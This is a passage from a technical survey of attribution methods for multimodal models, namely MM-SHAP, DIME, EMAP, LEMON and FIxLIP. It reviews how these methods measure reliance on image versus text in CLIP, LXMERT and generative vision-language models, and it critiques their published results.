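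Sentences about absent things are harder still, because there is no particular region to highlight. "There are no children" is true of the photograph because no part of it shows a child, and hiding any one region leaves the sentence just as true. Parcalabescu and Frank judged the attributions more sensible when a caption said that something was present than when it said that something was absent. They explained this by the models' training on matching pictures and captions, but the lack of a region to highlight may be part of the reason.

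### When picture and text both have gaps

Removing a word from a question can turn it into a different question. Without "colour", "What colour is the dog?" becomes "What is the dog?", and a change in the model's answer from "brown" to "a terrier" may be correct. The word's attribution then combines the effect of losing information with the effect of answering a different question. Replacing the word with a similar one also changes the question, and a mask token makes it ambiguous.

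Removing an image region can remove the object that a question is about. If a grey patch covers the dog, "What colour is the dog?" has no good answer, although "grey" would be a reasonable attempt. With a black patch, the model might answer "black". The explanation would then depend on the fill colour even if the model had no missingness bias.

Hiding an entire picture or sentence doesn't avoid these problems. Parcalabescu and Frank describe a picture of a dog with a caption about a cat. A model that compares the two will correctly report a mismatch. It will probably still report a mismatch without the picture, so if we measure the picture's importance by the loss of accuracy, we get zero, even though the model used it.

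On questions about pictures, LXMERT's accuracy was 72.5 per cent with both the picture and the question, 31 per cent without the picture, and 8 per cent without the question. Parcalabescu and Frank think this reflects the task more than the model, because a phrase such as "How many" narrows the possible answers. LXMERT without the picture also did worse than Tan and Bansal's text-only baseline. The two results may come from different test sets, but the gap suggests that some of LXMERT's drop in accuracy came from the unfamiliar input rather than the missing information.

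Patches and words also differ in how much each contains, since one word can name an object that covers many patches. Baniecki and colleagues give the example of a CLIP input with 196 image tokens and 30 text tokens. Suppose a dog covers 20 of the patches, the text includes the word "dog", and a program hides each patch and word independently with probability one half. The word is hidden in half of the masked inputs, but all 20 patches are hidden together in only about one in a million. Masking every patch and word with the same probability therefore tests the model without the word far more often than without the whole animal.

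Dividing the image into a few large squares brings the number of image regions closer to the number of words. Parcalabescu and Frank adjust the size of the squares to the length of the text, usually ending up with 16, although this choice affects the shares credited to image and text. Even when the numbers are equal, the units aren't equivalent, because a square may contain the whole dog or only lawn, and "the" counts as one unit just as "dog" does.

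## How MM-SHAP measures reliance on image and text

A model that receives a picture and a question can do well on a test while using only one of them. Parcalabescu and Frank call this unimodal collapse. Their example is a model that answers "two" to questions beginning "How many" because that was the most common answer in its training data. They designed MM-SHAP to measure how much a model relies on the image and how much on the text. It computes a Shapley value for every image patch and text token, sums the absolute values separately for image and text, and reports each sum as a share of the total.

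### Why accuracy without the picture is a poor guide

An older test deletes the picture and measures how far accuracy falls:

V = accuracy(image and text) − accuracy(text alone)

On a single question, accuracy is 1 or 0. If the model answers wrongly with the picture, it will probably answer wrongly without it too, which makes V 0. But the model may have relied heavily on the picture and, for example, mistaken a dog for a sheep.

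V can also miss reliance on the image when the model answers correctly. If the picture raises the probability of a match from 0.55 to 0.99, the model accepts the caption either way, so V is again 0. The same happens with mismatched captions, as in the earlier example of a dog picture with a caption about a cat.

MM-SHAP avoids these problems by explaining the model's numerical output, such as the probability that the image and caption match, whether or not the model's answer is correct.

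### From token values to two shares

The method puts patches and text tokens into one calculation, as the earlier dog example did with its two regions and one word. It then takes

Φ_I = Σ |φⱼ| over the image patches

Φ_T = Σ |φⱼ| over the text tokens

text share = Φ_T / (Φ_I + Φ_T)

and the image share is the remainder. In model A of the dog example, the dog region and the grass have Shapley values of 0.4 and 0.1, and the word "dog" has 0.4. The image share is therefore 0.5/0.9, or 56 per cent.

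Parcalabescu and Frank use absolute values because they want to know whether a token matters, regardless of whether it raises or lowers the output. But the direction of the effect is useful information. LXMERT gave one picture a 99.5 per cent probability of matching its correct caption and a 99.4 per cent probability of matching a caption that wrongly mentioned a keyboard. The word "keyboard" raised the second score when it should have lowered it, but it would count towards the text share in the same way in either case.

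Dividing by the total also discards how much the output changed. If masking never changes a model's output by more than 0.001, its shares still add up to 100 per cent and look as definite as those of a model whose output changes by 0.9.

For p tokens, the program samples 2p + 1 masks. A 40-token input therefore gets 81 of about 1.1 trillion possible masks, roughly the number needed to add the tokens one at a time in two different orders. Processing one picture and caption took about 2 seconds with ALBEF, 3 with CLIP and 15 with LXMERT, whose object detector has to run again for every mask.

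So few masks give only rough values for a single picture, and Parcalabescu and Frank used ten times as many for the examples they displayed. Averaging over a whole dataset removes less of this error than they argue, because the method takes absolute values first. If a patch has a true value of 0 and its estimate has a standard error of 0.01, the absolute value of the estimate averages about 0.008. Sixteen such patches add almost 0.13, on average, to the image's sum for each picture. When there are similar numbers of patches and text tokens, this noise probably moves the image and text shares towards 50 per cent.

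### Results for CLIP, LXMERT and ALBEF

Parcalabescu and Frank first applied the measure to models from 2019 to 2021, including four versions of ALBEF, each fine-tuned for a different purpose. They used VALSE, the source of the earlier pairs of correct and slightly altered captions, and 1,500 pictures from MSCOCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs. For MSCOCO, they used random captions as the wrong ones. The table gives the average text share in per cent.

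| Model | VALSE, correct caption | MSCOCO, correct caption | MSCOCO, random caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 50.7 | 50.3 | 52.9 |
| LXMERT | 41.9 | 35.5 | 62.8 |
| ALBEF, image retrieval on MSCOCO | 60.9 | 63.4 | 54.3 |
| ALBEF, image retrieval on Flickr30k | 60.6 | 61.1 | 56.6 |
| ALBEF, locating described objects | 56.0 | 56.6 | 58.9 |
| ALBEF, question answering | 62.4 | 64.1 | 62.8 |

Earlier studies each found that all their models leaned the same way, but they disagreed about whether that was towards the image or the text. Measured with MM-SHAP, LXMERT leaned towards the image on correct captions, ALBEF leaned towards the text, and CLIP was balanced. Parcalabescu and Frank expected CLIP to be balanced because it processes image and text separately until the end. Sampling noise would also produce a figure close to 50 per cent, so CLIP's balance is weaker evidence than the imbalances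 in the other two models.

LXMERT's text share rose from 35.5 to 62.8 per cent when random captions replaced the correct ones. The share therefore depends on the input as well as the model, and calling LXMERT a "visual" model is incomplete without specifying the kind of input. LXMERT rejected 99.1 per cent of the random captions, so its matching probability must usually have been low, and the 62.8 per cent may be a share of a much smaller total effect than the 35.5 per cent. On VALSE, where only a phrase in the caption changes, LXMERT's text share hardly changed (41.9 and 43.7 per cent).

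The question-answering version of ALBEF rejected every VALSE caption, but its text share was still about 62 per cent for both correct and incorrect captions. Parcalabescu and Frank consider it an advantage that the measure works even when a model fails at the task. But someone who saw only the share would not learn that the model gave the same verdict every time.

The counting test raises a similar doubt. Models tend to prefer small numbers, which are more common in training captions. LXMERT ranked the correct caption higher in 69.2 per cent of cases when the correct numbers were small, but in only 42.6 per cent when the correct numbers were larger and the wrong captions contained small ones. Its text share went from 47.3 to 46.4 per cent, so it did not reflect the preference for certain number words, which is the sort of bias that leads to unimodal collapse.

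### The Perceptual Score and its different verdict

Gat, Schwartz and Schwing (2021) had found in *Perceptual Score* that LXMERT relied more on the text than on the image. They measured how much accuracy fell when they replaced a question's image with one from another randomly chosen question, or kept the image and replaced the question. Unlike black squares, a replacement image is a real photograph, though it may have nothing to do with the question.

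LXMERT answered 68.97 per cent of the VQA questions correctly. With random pictures its accuracy fell by 32.51 points, and with random questions by 41.56. Almost all of the difference came from open questions, whose answers are not a number or a yes or no.

| Question type | Loss with a random picture | Loss with a random question |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 20.72 | 21.46 |
| Number | 38.18 | 39.69 |
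| Other | 44.05 | 57.39 |

LXMERT answered 16.81 per cent of the open questions correctly when given a random picture, but only 3.47 per cent when given a random question. This greater reliance on text reflects the task at least as much as the model, as it did in the earlier test that removed the picture or the question.

Parcalabescu and Frank disagreed with this verdict and sided with Stella Frank, Bugliarello and Elliott, who had found in 2021 that LXMERT relied more on images. They cited their own text share of 41.9 per cent, but that figure comes from judging captions in VALSE, while the Perceptual Score comes from answering questions. On VQA questions, MM-SHAP gave LXMERT a text share of 51.5 per cent. Converting the two accuracy losses into shares in the same way, which Gat and colleagues did not do, gives a text share of 56 per cent. Most of the apparent conflict therefore disappears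 once the task is the same, since the two shares differ by less than 5 points and Parcalabescu and Frank report a standard deviation of about 12 points between samples.

Unlike MM-SHAP, the Perceptual Score counts only changes in correctness, so it misses cases where the model used the picture but misread it. *SHAPE* (2022) adds that swapping pictures at random mixes two cases. A replacement from a question with the same answer may do no harm, while one from a question with a different answer can mislead the model. These effects can cancel in the average, so *SHAPE* proposes scoring them separately.

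Accuracy can still reveal a severe collapse. Gat and colleagues tested CSS, a model trained on extra examples with masked objects or words. They used a version of VQA in which answer frequencies differ between the training and test sets. CSS answered 83.11 per cent of yes-or-no questions correctly with the right pictures and 82.52 per cent with random ones. They suspected that the extra examples had simply changed how often the model said "yes". To check, they trained an older model on CSS's samples without altering the pictures or questions, and its overall accuracy rose from 52.23 to 57.54 per cent, almost matching CSS's 57.89.

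### Generative models and their stated reasons

A model that answers in sentences has a separate output for each token it produces. Parcalabescu and Frank (2025), in *Do Vision & Language Decoders Use Images and Text Equally?*, therefore compute Shapley values for every output token. They scale each token's values so that their absolute values add up to 1, average the scaled values over the output tokens, and calculate the image and text shares from these averages. The values keep their signs during averaging, so a patch with a positive value for one output token and a negative value for another can average close to zero and add little to the image share.

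The experiments covered four models with 7 billion parameters each, released between October 2023 and August 2024, and usually used 100 samples per dataset. The tasks were open questions from VQA and GQA, two datasets of questions about pictures, and multiple-choice questions about which of two captions was correct.

The models also generated explanations, either after the answer or as reasoning before it. Parcalabescu and Frank used CC-SHAP to compare how much each input token contributed to the answer and to the explanation. CC-SHAP is the cosine similarity of the two lists of contributions. It is 1 if the tokens contribute in the same proportions, 0 if the lists are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. These are the results for VQA, with text shares in per cent.

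| Model | Text share, answer | Text share, explanation afterwards | Text share, reasoning first | CC-SHAP, explanation afterwards | CC-SHAP, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BakLLaVA | 87 | 63 | 61 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral | 97 | 69 | 71 | −0.07 | −0.09 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna | 89 | 84 | 83 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| mPLUG-Owl3 | 85 | 83 | 83 | 0.43 | 0.34 |

Across all tasks, text shares for answers were between 84 and 97 per cent. They were slightly lower on the balanced version of GQA, where the wording gives fewer clues. The paper's text describes them as higher there, but its table and explanation both fit a decrease.

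The MSCOCO results suggest that these models can depend on the picture even when its share is low. LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral chose the correct caption in all 100 cases with a text share of 96 per cent and an image share of 4 per cent. If the wrong captions were again random ones from other pictures, the text alone could not have shown which caption was correct, so the model must have used the picture to choose.

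The prompt probably explains part of the difference in text share between the older models, at about 50 per cent, and the newer ones, at about 90 per cent. CLIP, LXMERT and ALBEF received only a caption or question, while the generative models also received instructions. In the multiple-choice tasks, the generative models' prompts contained two captions and a request to answer with a letter. Removing some of these words can make the model stop answering in the expected form. The probability of the original answer then falls sharply, and MM-SHAP attributes the drop to the text. The difference therefore reflects both a change of model and a change in what counts as text.

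All four models relied more on the image for explanations than for answers. Parcalabescu and Frank ask why a model would use the picture to justify an answer it gave largely without it. When asked where the horse was in one picture, BakLLaVA answered that it was on the sidewalk. The text share was 90 per cent for this answer and 63 per cent for the explanation, which described the rider, the cars and the traffic lights. A longer description draws on more of the picture than a two-word answer, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that the model made up the explanation afterwards.

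CC-SHAP does not check what an explanation says, either, so an explanation can draw on the same tokens as the answer and still give a false reason. Parcalabescu and Frank therefore describe it as a measure of self-consistency, not faithfulness. On VALSE, three of the models averaged between −0.04 and −0.06 for explanations given after the answer, and mPLUG-Owl3 averaged 0.12. Values this close to zero suggest that the attributions for the answer and the explanation are unrelated more than that they are opposite, but noise in the Shapley values would also push the similarity towards zero.

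The results for prompts that ask the model to reason before answering need extra caution, because these prompts cut BakLLaVA's accuracy on VQA from 72 to 31 per cent and also lowered the accuracy of the other two LLaVA-type models. Only mPLUG-Owl3 stayed about as accurate, dropping from 86 to 84 per cent.

Other tests of a model's stated reasons edit the input or the reasoning and check whether the answer changes. On the open questions, several of these tests gave scores of 0 or 100 per cent for all three models tested, probably because they count any new wording as a new answer. One test inserted "trial-and-error" before "horse", and BakLLaVA answered "City intersection". This answer was also correct, but the test classed the model's explanation as unfaithful. CC-SHAP avoids judging whether two answers mean the same, but it took about 25 minutes per sample for the LLaVA-NeXT models on one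 graphics processor.

### Later measurements

Research from 2025 and 2026 mostly confirms that generative models depend heavily on text. *The Cost of Language* (2026) tested this without Shapley values, by replacing each token's embedding with the nearest of a limited set of cluster centres, which removes its finer detail. Across seven models and six visual tasks, doing this to the text that follows the image reduced accuracy four times as much as doing it to the image. The paper warns that replacing text also disrupts the task and the way the model gives its answer, a problem MM-SHAP also has with the prompt. *Dr. SHAP-AV* (2026), which adapts the generative version of MM-SHAP to speech recognition from sound and video, leaves prompt and special tokens out of its analysis.

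In *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words*, Pollard and Wray (2025) measured six video models on small samples from four multiple-choice datasets. They treated each frame and each word as one component and calculated separate shares for the video, the question and the answer options. For five of the six models, the video's share was less than balanced in nearly every case.

They also removed each part entirely, which gives a rare check on the shares. For LLaVA-Video on 50 questions about first-person videos, the video and the question each had a share of 15 per cent. Removing the video lowered accuracy from 72 to 46 per cent, while removing the question raised it to 76 per cent. Two inputs with equal shares therefore had very different effects on accuracy. The accuracy test has its own flaws, but the drop shows that the model used the video more than a 15 per cent share might suggest.

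The format of the test also affects the measured contributions. When Pollard and Wray added more wrong options to each question, the average contribution of a video frame rose relative to that of a word in the options. A model's share on one benchmark may therefore be a poor guide to how it would treat the same videos in response to an open question.

*Investigating Modality Contribution in Audio LLMs for Music* (Morais and Fuentes, 2025) also found that a model can use an input that has a low MM-SHAP share. The paper applied MM-SHAP to two models that answer questions about music. The more accurate model relied more on text, but the models could locate important sound events even when the audio's overall share was low.

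### How the number of patches changes the share

Model A's image share is 56 per cent when the dog is in a single patch. A finer grid changes how SHAP divides the credit, as in the earlier example with two halves of the dog. The table gives the resulting image shares, with the grass still in one patch. These figures are calculated for the invented model and are not published measurements.

| Patches covering the dog | Image share if all are needed | Image share if any one is enough |
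|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 56% |
| 2 | 70% | 41% |
| 4 | 82% | 29% |
| 16 | 95% | 16% |

Within each column, the model, the picture and the sentence stay the same, and only the grid changes. If all the patches are needed, each one gets as much credit for the joint effect as the word does, so the image's total share grows with the number of patches. If any one patch is enough, the patches are interchangeable but the word is still required, so the word's share grows instead.

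Parcalabescu and Frank reduce this problem by matching the number of patches to the length of the text. The generative models have longer prompts, so their images were usually split into 36 patches instead of 16. Matching prevents the most lopsided comparisons, such as 576 patches against ten words. It also gives different models the same grid for the same picture and caption, as long as they receive the same text.

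MM-SHAP cannot control how many patches an object such as a dog covers, or whether the model needs all of them. A small dog may fit in one patch while a large one fills four. A longer caption produces a finer grid, so adding a few words can change the image share even if the model ignores those words. Since the generative models had finer grids than CLIP, LXMERT and ALBEF, the grid may account for some of the drop in image share between the two studies. Repeating the measurement on the same inputs with 16, 36 and 64 patches would show how much.

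Pollard and Wray propose another correction, which divides each sum by the number of components before calculating the shares, because a long video can otherwise reach a large total through many small values. For VideoLLaMA3 on the first-person videos, this lowered the video's share from 30 to 14 per cent. In model A, the same correction gives the image 38 per cent when the dog fits in one patch, 44 per cent when the dog is split across two patches that are both needed, and 19 per cent when either patch is enough. The corrected share therefore still depends on the grid. The correction also adds a new weakness, since extra patches of empty sky would lower the image's average without changing what the model does.

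A simpler remedy is to treat the whole picture as one component and the whole sentence as another. Model A then has an image share of 56 per cent no matter how many patches the dog is divided into, and the calculation takes only four queries. However, this method no longer shows which patches or words mattered, and it relies on the model's output for a blank picture. It also gives model B the same 56 per cent as model A, because the shares leave out the interaction that distinguishes the two models.

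## How DIME and LEMON adapt LIME to image and text together

LXMERT answered "glass" when asked "What is the table made of?" about a photograph of a glass table with a wine glass and a bottle. An ordinary LIME explanation highlighted parts of the table, but also the bottle. *DIME* (Lyu, Liang and colleagues, 2022) uses this example to show that such an explanation doesn't reveal why a region matters. The bottle may count because a picture full of glass objects makes "glass" a likely answer to many questions, or because LXMERT mistakenly matched the word "table" to the bottle. Adding the question's words to the same linear fit doesn't distinguish these possibilities, because each region still gets a single weight that cannot change with the words.

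DIME splits the model's output into what the image and text contribute separately and what depends on their combination, then runs LIME on each part. The split comes from an earlier method called EMAP.

### Averaging over other pictures and other texts

Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, introduced EMAP to test whether a model's accuracy depends on combining image and text. They call a model additive if its score for a text t and an image v is a plain sum:

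f(t, v) = f_T(t) + f_V(v)

In an additive model, a picture contributes the same amount whatever text accompanies it. EMAP finds the additive scores closest to those of a given model. It takes N pairs of images and texts, runs the model on all N² combinations, including the mismatched ones, and computes for each pair

separate part = average score of this text over all images + average score of this image over all texts − average of all N² scores

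Subtracting the last term keeps the overall level from being counted twice. One formula in the paper has a plus sign there, but the algorithm and the worked example subtract. Hessel and Lee proved that no other additive scores have a smaller total squared error over the N² combinations. The joint part is the original score minus the separate part.

Two photographs and two captions are enough for an example. An invented model scores 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

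| | "a dog" | "a cat" |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a dog | 1 | 0 |
| Photograph of a cat | 0 | 1 |

Each row, each column and the whole table average 0.5. The separate part is therefore 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5 for all four pairs, and the joint part is +0.5 for the matches and −0.5 for the mismatches. Without the joint part, matches and mismatches have the same score.

Hessel and Lee replaced models' scores with their separate image and text parts and measured how much accuracy fell. LXMERT's accuracy fell from 70.3 to 40.5 per cent on VQA 2.0, a version of the VQA test balanced so that the same question can have different answers for different pictures. Always giving the most common answer scored 23.4 per cent on that test. On GQA, LXMERT's accuracy fell from 60.3 to 41.0 per cent.

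They then tried seven tasks based on social media posts, such as predicting the sentiment of a tweet with a picture. On six of these, the best model that could combine image and text performed almost as well when reduced to its additive version, and the two versions gave the same label more than 95 per cent of the time. Some of these models had beaten a simple additive model, which researchers might have taken as evidence that they combined image and text.

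But unchanged labels don't prove that a model's scores lack interactions. Suppose a model scores 1 if the picture shows a dog and the caption mentions one, and 0 otherwise. Across all four pairings of two pictures and two captions, where only one picture and one caption have a dog, the separate part is 0.75 when both have a dog, 0.25 when only one does, and −0.25 when neither does. A cut-off of 0.5 gives the same labels as the original scores, even though the effect of a dog in the picture depends entirely on the caption.

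Hessel and Lee note that additive models can fit 14 of the 16 possible yes-or-no functions of one text feature and one image feature. The exceptions are "yes if the two agree", the function in the example with two animals, and "yes if they differ". They also sampled more than five million random logical functions of three text features and three image features, and found none that an additive model fitted perfectly.

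### Running LIME on each part

EMAP measures how much of a score is joint, but doesn't identify which regions or words contribute. DIME identifies them by running LIME on one input at a time while holding the other fixed. For the image, it masks regions of the photograph as LIME does, computes the separate and joint parts of each masked photograph's score, and fits a linear surrogate to each part. It then does the same for the text, giving four explanations in total, two for each input.

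The benefit is clearest with a pair of models like A and B in the earlier dog example, which get the same weights from an equally weighted linear fit. One is the matching model above, which scores 0 if either the dog region or the word "dog" is missing. The other adds 0.5 for a dog in the picture and 0.5 for the word "dog".

DIME distinguishes the two models. If the averages still come from the original photographs and captions, hiding the dog gives these results:

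| Model | Fall in the separate part | Fall in the joint part |
|---|---|---|
| Matches image and text | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Adds separate scores | 0.5 | 0 |

DIME's code replaces the original photograph in the table with the altered one before averaging. This changes the first row to 0.75 and 0.25 when there are only two photographs, but makes little difference when there are many.

For the glass table, the separate explanation of the image highlighted the bottle, the wine glass and the table, while the joint explanation highlighted only the table. LXMERT had therefore connected the question with the right object, and the bottle had only made "glass" a more likely answer in general.

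### The 2022 experiments

The best evidence for DIME comes from an artificial task with a known rule. Lyu and colleagues trained a small network on pairs of vectors, each with ten random numbers. They labeled each pair by adding the sum of all twenty numbers to the dot product of the two vectors and taking the sign of the result. The sum combines separate contributions from each vector, while the dot product is an interaction between them, so DIME's separate and joint explanations each had a correct answer. Over 1,000 test cases, the separate explanations had an average correlation of about 0.98 with the correct ones, and the joint explanations about 0.95. Plain LIME's explanations had correlations of between 0.63 and 0.70 with both correct answers, so it had mixed the separate contributions with the interaction.

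The DIME paper also tested LXMERT on VQA 2.0 and MDETR, another vision-language model, on CLEVR, a set of questions about computer-generated shapes. In 100 cases from each dataset, it changed the question but kept the picture and the answer being explained. The joint explanation of the picture changed considerably for LXMERT (a cosine distance of 0.808) and less for MDETR (0.295), while the separate explanation hardly changed (0.001 and 0.005). The second result is weaker evidence than it looks because the formula all but guarantees it. When only the picture varies, the question's own average is almost constant, so the separate weights barely change.

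MDETR correctly answers 99.7 per cent of CLEVR questions, which are hard to answer without combining text and image. As expected, the joint weights for the image were more than four times the separate ones. The separate weights for the text were still about 60 per cent of the joint ones, perhaps because a question's wording narrows the possible answers.

Five people with some background in machine learning looked at 52 of LXMERT's answers. They judged whether each answer depended mainly on the text, the image, the two in combination, or a mix of separate and joint contributions. They saw LIME's explanations first and then DIME's. Their average confidence rose from 2.23 to 3.77 on a five-point scale, and agreement among them rose from 0.18 to 0.57, where 1 is perfect. But nobody knew the correct categories, so these figures don't show that the judgements became more accurate.

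In another exercise, annotators used DIME to check whether LXMERT had found the regions needed to answer a question. They could decide in 118 of 140 cases, and in 69 of those LXMERT had found all the regions. The paper reports that it found none in 34 cases, but this count must be an error, because the three categories then add up to 138 instead of 118. A count of 14 would fit the other totals.

The individual cases are more informative. In eight of the 118, LXMERT picked the wrong object, but one with the right property. For example, it picked a white cat next to a dog when the question was about the dog's white paws. In another case, the joint explanation correctly marked a baseball bat, but the text's separate contribution was stronger and the model answered "glove".

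In *MultiViz*, Liang, Lyu and colleagues (2022), a largely overlapping team, tested whether information about interactions helps people predict a model's answers. They reported that people predicted 55 per cent of LXMERT's answers correctly when they saw only the importance of each input, and 65 per cent when they also saw interactions, though each group had only three people. MultiViz finds interactions differently, from second derivatives of the output with respect to a word and a part of the image. These derivatives are zero for any additive model, but computing them requires access to the network's internals.

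### What the averages cost and depend on

DIME computes its table of N² scores once, then makes N queries for every mask because it must combine each altered picture with all N texts. With 100 reference pairs and 1,000 masks per input, the first explanation of both image and text takes 210,000 queries, compared with 2,000 for running plain LIME on each. A third kind of input would increase the table to N³ scores.

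DIME also needs the model to provide a numerical score for every possible answer. Lyu and colleagues tried it on a model that outputs only its chosen answer, scoring that answer 1 and all others −1. DIME often produced nothing meaningful because the masks did not change the answer. Users of a commercial model that returns only text would have the same difficulty.

The choice of reference inputs is a deeper problem because it changes what "separate" means. In the matching model, the score for a dog in the picture always depends on the caption, yet hiding the dog lowers the separate part by 0.5 because the dog matches one of the two captions. With the same model and photograph but 100 captions, only one of which mentions a dog, the dog region would get 0.01 in the separate explanation and 0.99 in the joint one. If half of the captions mentioned dogs, it would get 0.5 in each again. A separate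 contribution is an average over the chosen texts, so it doesn't show what the model would do with the image alone.

Many of the combinations are also unnatural, such as a question about a table paired with a photograph of a zebra. Averaging over all images, not just those that plausibly go with a text, matches the marginal version of SHAP and has the same weakness.

InterSHAP, a more recent measure, avoids the reference table by hiding whole inputs. *Quantifying Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Glioma Survival Prediction via InterSHAP* (2026) applies it to a model that predicts the survival of brain tumour patients from tissue images and RNA data. InterSHAP queries the model four times per patient, with both inputs, with each alone, and with neither. The interaction is half the value given by the earlier formula for the dog region and the word. The paper replaces a missing input with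 its average embedding, so the result depends on this removal rule instead of a set of other texts and images.

All these measures depend on the scale of the output. The glioma paper explains the logarithm of the risk because converting it to the risk would turn a sum of contributions into a product, creating an interaction that the network had not learned. EMAP and DIME use raw scores, and converting those to probabilities could create interactions in the same way.

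*MSCR* (2026) uses a version of InterSHAP for whole datasets, which averages interactions over all samples before taking absolute values. Interactions with opposite signs, like the +0.5 and −0.5 in the two-animal example, can then cancel, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that a model treats its inputs separately.

### LEMON's single surrogate

Qin, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *LEMON*, published in February 2026, return to a single fit over all the components. LEMON hides superpixels and words in the same mask, queries the model once per mask, and fits a linear surrogate g with one weight βⱼ for each superpixel and word. It chooses the weights to minimise

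(1/2N) Σ πᵢ (yᵢ − g(zᵢ))² + λ(1 − ρ) Σ τ_m ‖β_m‖ + λρ Σ |βⱼ|

The first term is LIME's weighted error over N masks, where yᵢ is the model's output for mask i and πᵢ is that mask's weight. In the second term, β_m is the list of weights for one modality (one kind of input, such as the image), and ‖β_m‖ is the square root of the sum of their squares. This term can remove a whole modality. The last term removes single components, as in Lasso. λ sets the strength of the penalty, ρ divides it between the last two terms, and τ_m corrects for the number of weights in each modality.

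LEMON also measures distance separately for each modality, as the share of that modality's components that a mask hides. It rescales these shares and averages them, so that 40 superpixels do not outweigh eight words. LEMON sets the kernel width to the median distance among the masks, so users don't have to choose one, but this width isn't necessarily the right one.

The size of each weight ranks the components, and the norm ‖β_m‖ ranks the modalities. But for the clinical test described below, Qin and colleagues calculated each modality's share from the sum of its absolute weights. The two measures can disagree. If four superpixels have weights of 0.2 and one word has a weight of 0.4, the image and the text have equal norms, but the image gets 67 per cent of the sum.

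Qin and colleagues compared LEMON with DIME and MM-SHAP on questions from VQA 2.0. CLIP scored how well the image matched a question joined to a candidate answer, while LXMERT answered the question directly. They defined the deletion score as the area above the curve, so higher is better, and agreement as the rank correlation between repeated runs.

| Model | Method | Deletion | Agreement | Thousand queries | Seconds |
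|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | DIME | 1.279 | 0.920 | 180.9 | 61.3 |
| CLIP | MM-SHAP | 0.757 | 0.716 | 96.0 | 9.8 |
| CLIP | LEMON | 1.099 | 0.679 | 2.7 | 7.5 |
| LXMERT | DIME | 1.412 | 0.554 | 263.6 | 42.6 |
| LXMERT | MM-SHAP | 0.991 | 0.688 | 103.6 | 30.7 |
| LXMERT | LEMON | 1.373 | 0.602 | 5.1 | 20.6 |

According to the paper's summary, LEMON reduces queries by a factor of 35 to 67 and runtime by a factor of 2 to 8. The query range applies only to CLIP, and the range for LXMERT works out to 20 to 51. The runtime range applies only to the comparison with DIME. LEMON was 1.3 to 1.5 times as fast as MM-SHAP.

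The reported query counts are puzzling. LEMON used 800 masks and should need one query for each, but its averages are about 2,700 and 5,100. By its standard rule, MM-SHAP needs only 81 masks for a 40-token input, far fewer than the 96,000 reported. Plain LIME is listed at 323,634 queries on CLIP and 3,447 on LXMERT, yet it took twice as long on LXMERT. Perhaps the software counted queries differently in each case. The runtimes are easier to trust, and they show a smaller but still useful speedup.

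LEMON's deletion scores are close to DIME's, but deletion tests have weaknesses. LEMON's explanations of CLIP also varied much more between runs than DIME's did, which Qin and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. The comparison includes LIME run separately on image and text, but not ordinary LIME fitted to both together. It therefore doesn't show how much grouping by modality contributes, especially as the settings put 90 per cent of the penalty on single components. Qin and colleagues also ask whether fine-tuning changes the evidence CLIP uses, but answer only with general remarks.

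### A chest X-ray, a note and the word "edema"

The clinical test used CaMCheX, a model that detects abnormalities from a chest X-ray, a clinical note and vital signs such as temperature. Radiologists had drawn ellipses around the abnormalities in the X-rays. Qin and colleagues kept only confident predictions where a radiologist had marked the same finding with high certainty, which left 24 cases, 11 of them enlarged hearts. On average, the image had 68 per cent of the total weight, the note 26 per cent and the vital signs 6 per cent.

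LEMON's eight strongest image regions covered a median of 97 per cent of the radiologists' ellipses. But the regions extended well beyond the ellipses, and the weighted share of the regions' area inside them was only 41 per cent. In the five cases of collapsed lung tissue, that share was 24 per cent. These figures measure the explanation's plausibility to radiologists, not its faithfulness to CaMCheX.

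One case resembles Agarwal's imagined system that relies on the word "cough". CaMCheX gave a 97.7 per cent probability of edema, a build-up of fluid, for a patient whose note already contained the word "edema". LEMON gave this word a weight of 29.66, the next word 0.18 and the vital signs zero. A doctor who saw these weights could reasonably ask whether the model had found anything in the X-ray.

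### Why LEMON cannot show an interaction

LEMON's formula for g has no term that multiplies a superpixel by a word, so it cannot represent an interaction between them. The group penalty affects which weights remain, but the surrogate is still a sum. Qin and colleagues call their explanations "first-order".

With one image region and one word, LEMON would therefore give each modality a 50 per cent share for both the matching model and the model that adds separate scores. In the edema case, LEMON likewise cannot show whether the word raised the probability alone or only together with something in the X-ray.

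A low R² would give some warning, as it did for model A. LEMON already calculates a weighted R² in an optional step that adjusts its distance measure, so displaying it would take little extra work. But interactions between two superpixels can also lower R², so a low value wouldn't prove that image and text interact.

DIME detects such interactions, but it doesn't show which image region goes with which word. Agarwal lists it among methods he considers either too narrowly designed or mere collections of separate analyses. This is harsh, since DIME's joint part measures what separate analyses miss. Still, DIME presents that part as one map of the picture and one list of words. For "a brown dog and a white cat", the map might highlight both animals and the list might contain all four nouns and adjectives, without showing whether the model connected "brown" with the dog or the cat.

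Adding product terms to LEMON's surrogate could make these connections visible. With 40 superpixels and eight words, this would add 320 weights, one for each superpixel-word pair, to the existing 48. *MultiSHAP* (2025) assigns values to such pairs using an extension of Shapley values. Qin and colleagues describe it as complementary to LEMON, but note that it often needs more queries.

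## How FIxLIP explains CLIP by pairs of patches and words

CLIP's output is the similarity between an image vector and a text vector, so a patch's effect depends on the caption. In a photograph of a small elephant with a white bird, the patch showing the bird supports the word "bird" but not the word "elephant". An explanation with one number per patch merges its effects on the two words.

FIxLIP, which Baniecki and colleagues presented at NeurIPS in 2025, gives a value to every patch, every word and every pair of them. For the elephant photograph, the pair values were positive between "elephant" and the patches that show the elephant, and between the words "white" and "bird" and the one patch that shows the bird. DIME's separate map and word list could not show which word went with which region.

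### Fitting a value to every pair

FIxLIP approximates CLIP's similarity for any mask M with

g(M) = e₀ + Σ eᵢ + Σ eᵢⱼ

The first sum runs over the visible tokens, which here include patches and pieces of text. The second runs over all pairs of visible tokens, whether a patch and a word, two patches, or two words.

In the dog example, the pair value of the dog region and the word "dog" is 0.8 in model A and 0 in model B. FIxLIP therefore distinguishes two models that SHAP explains identically.

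The values come from a least-squares fit to CLIP's similarity under many random masks. Each token stays visible with probability p, independently of the others. With n tokens and CLIP's output f(M), the fit minimises

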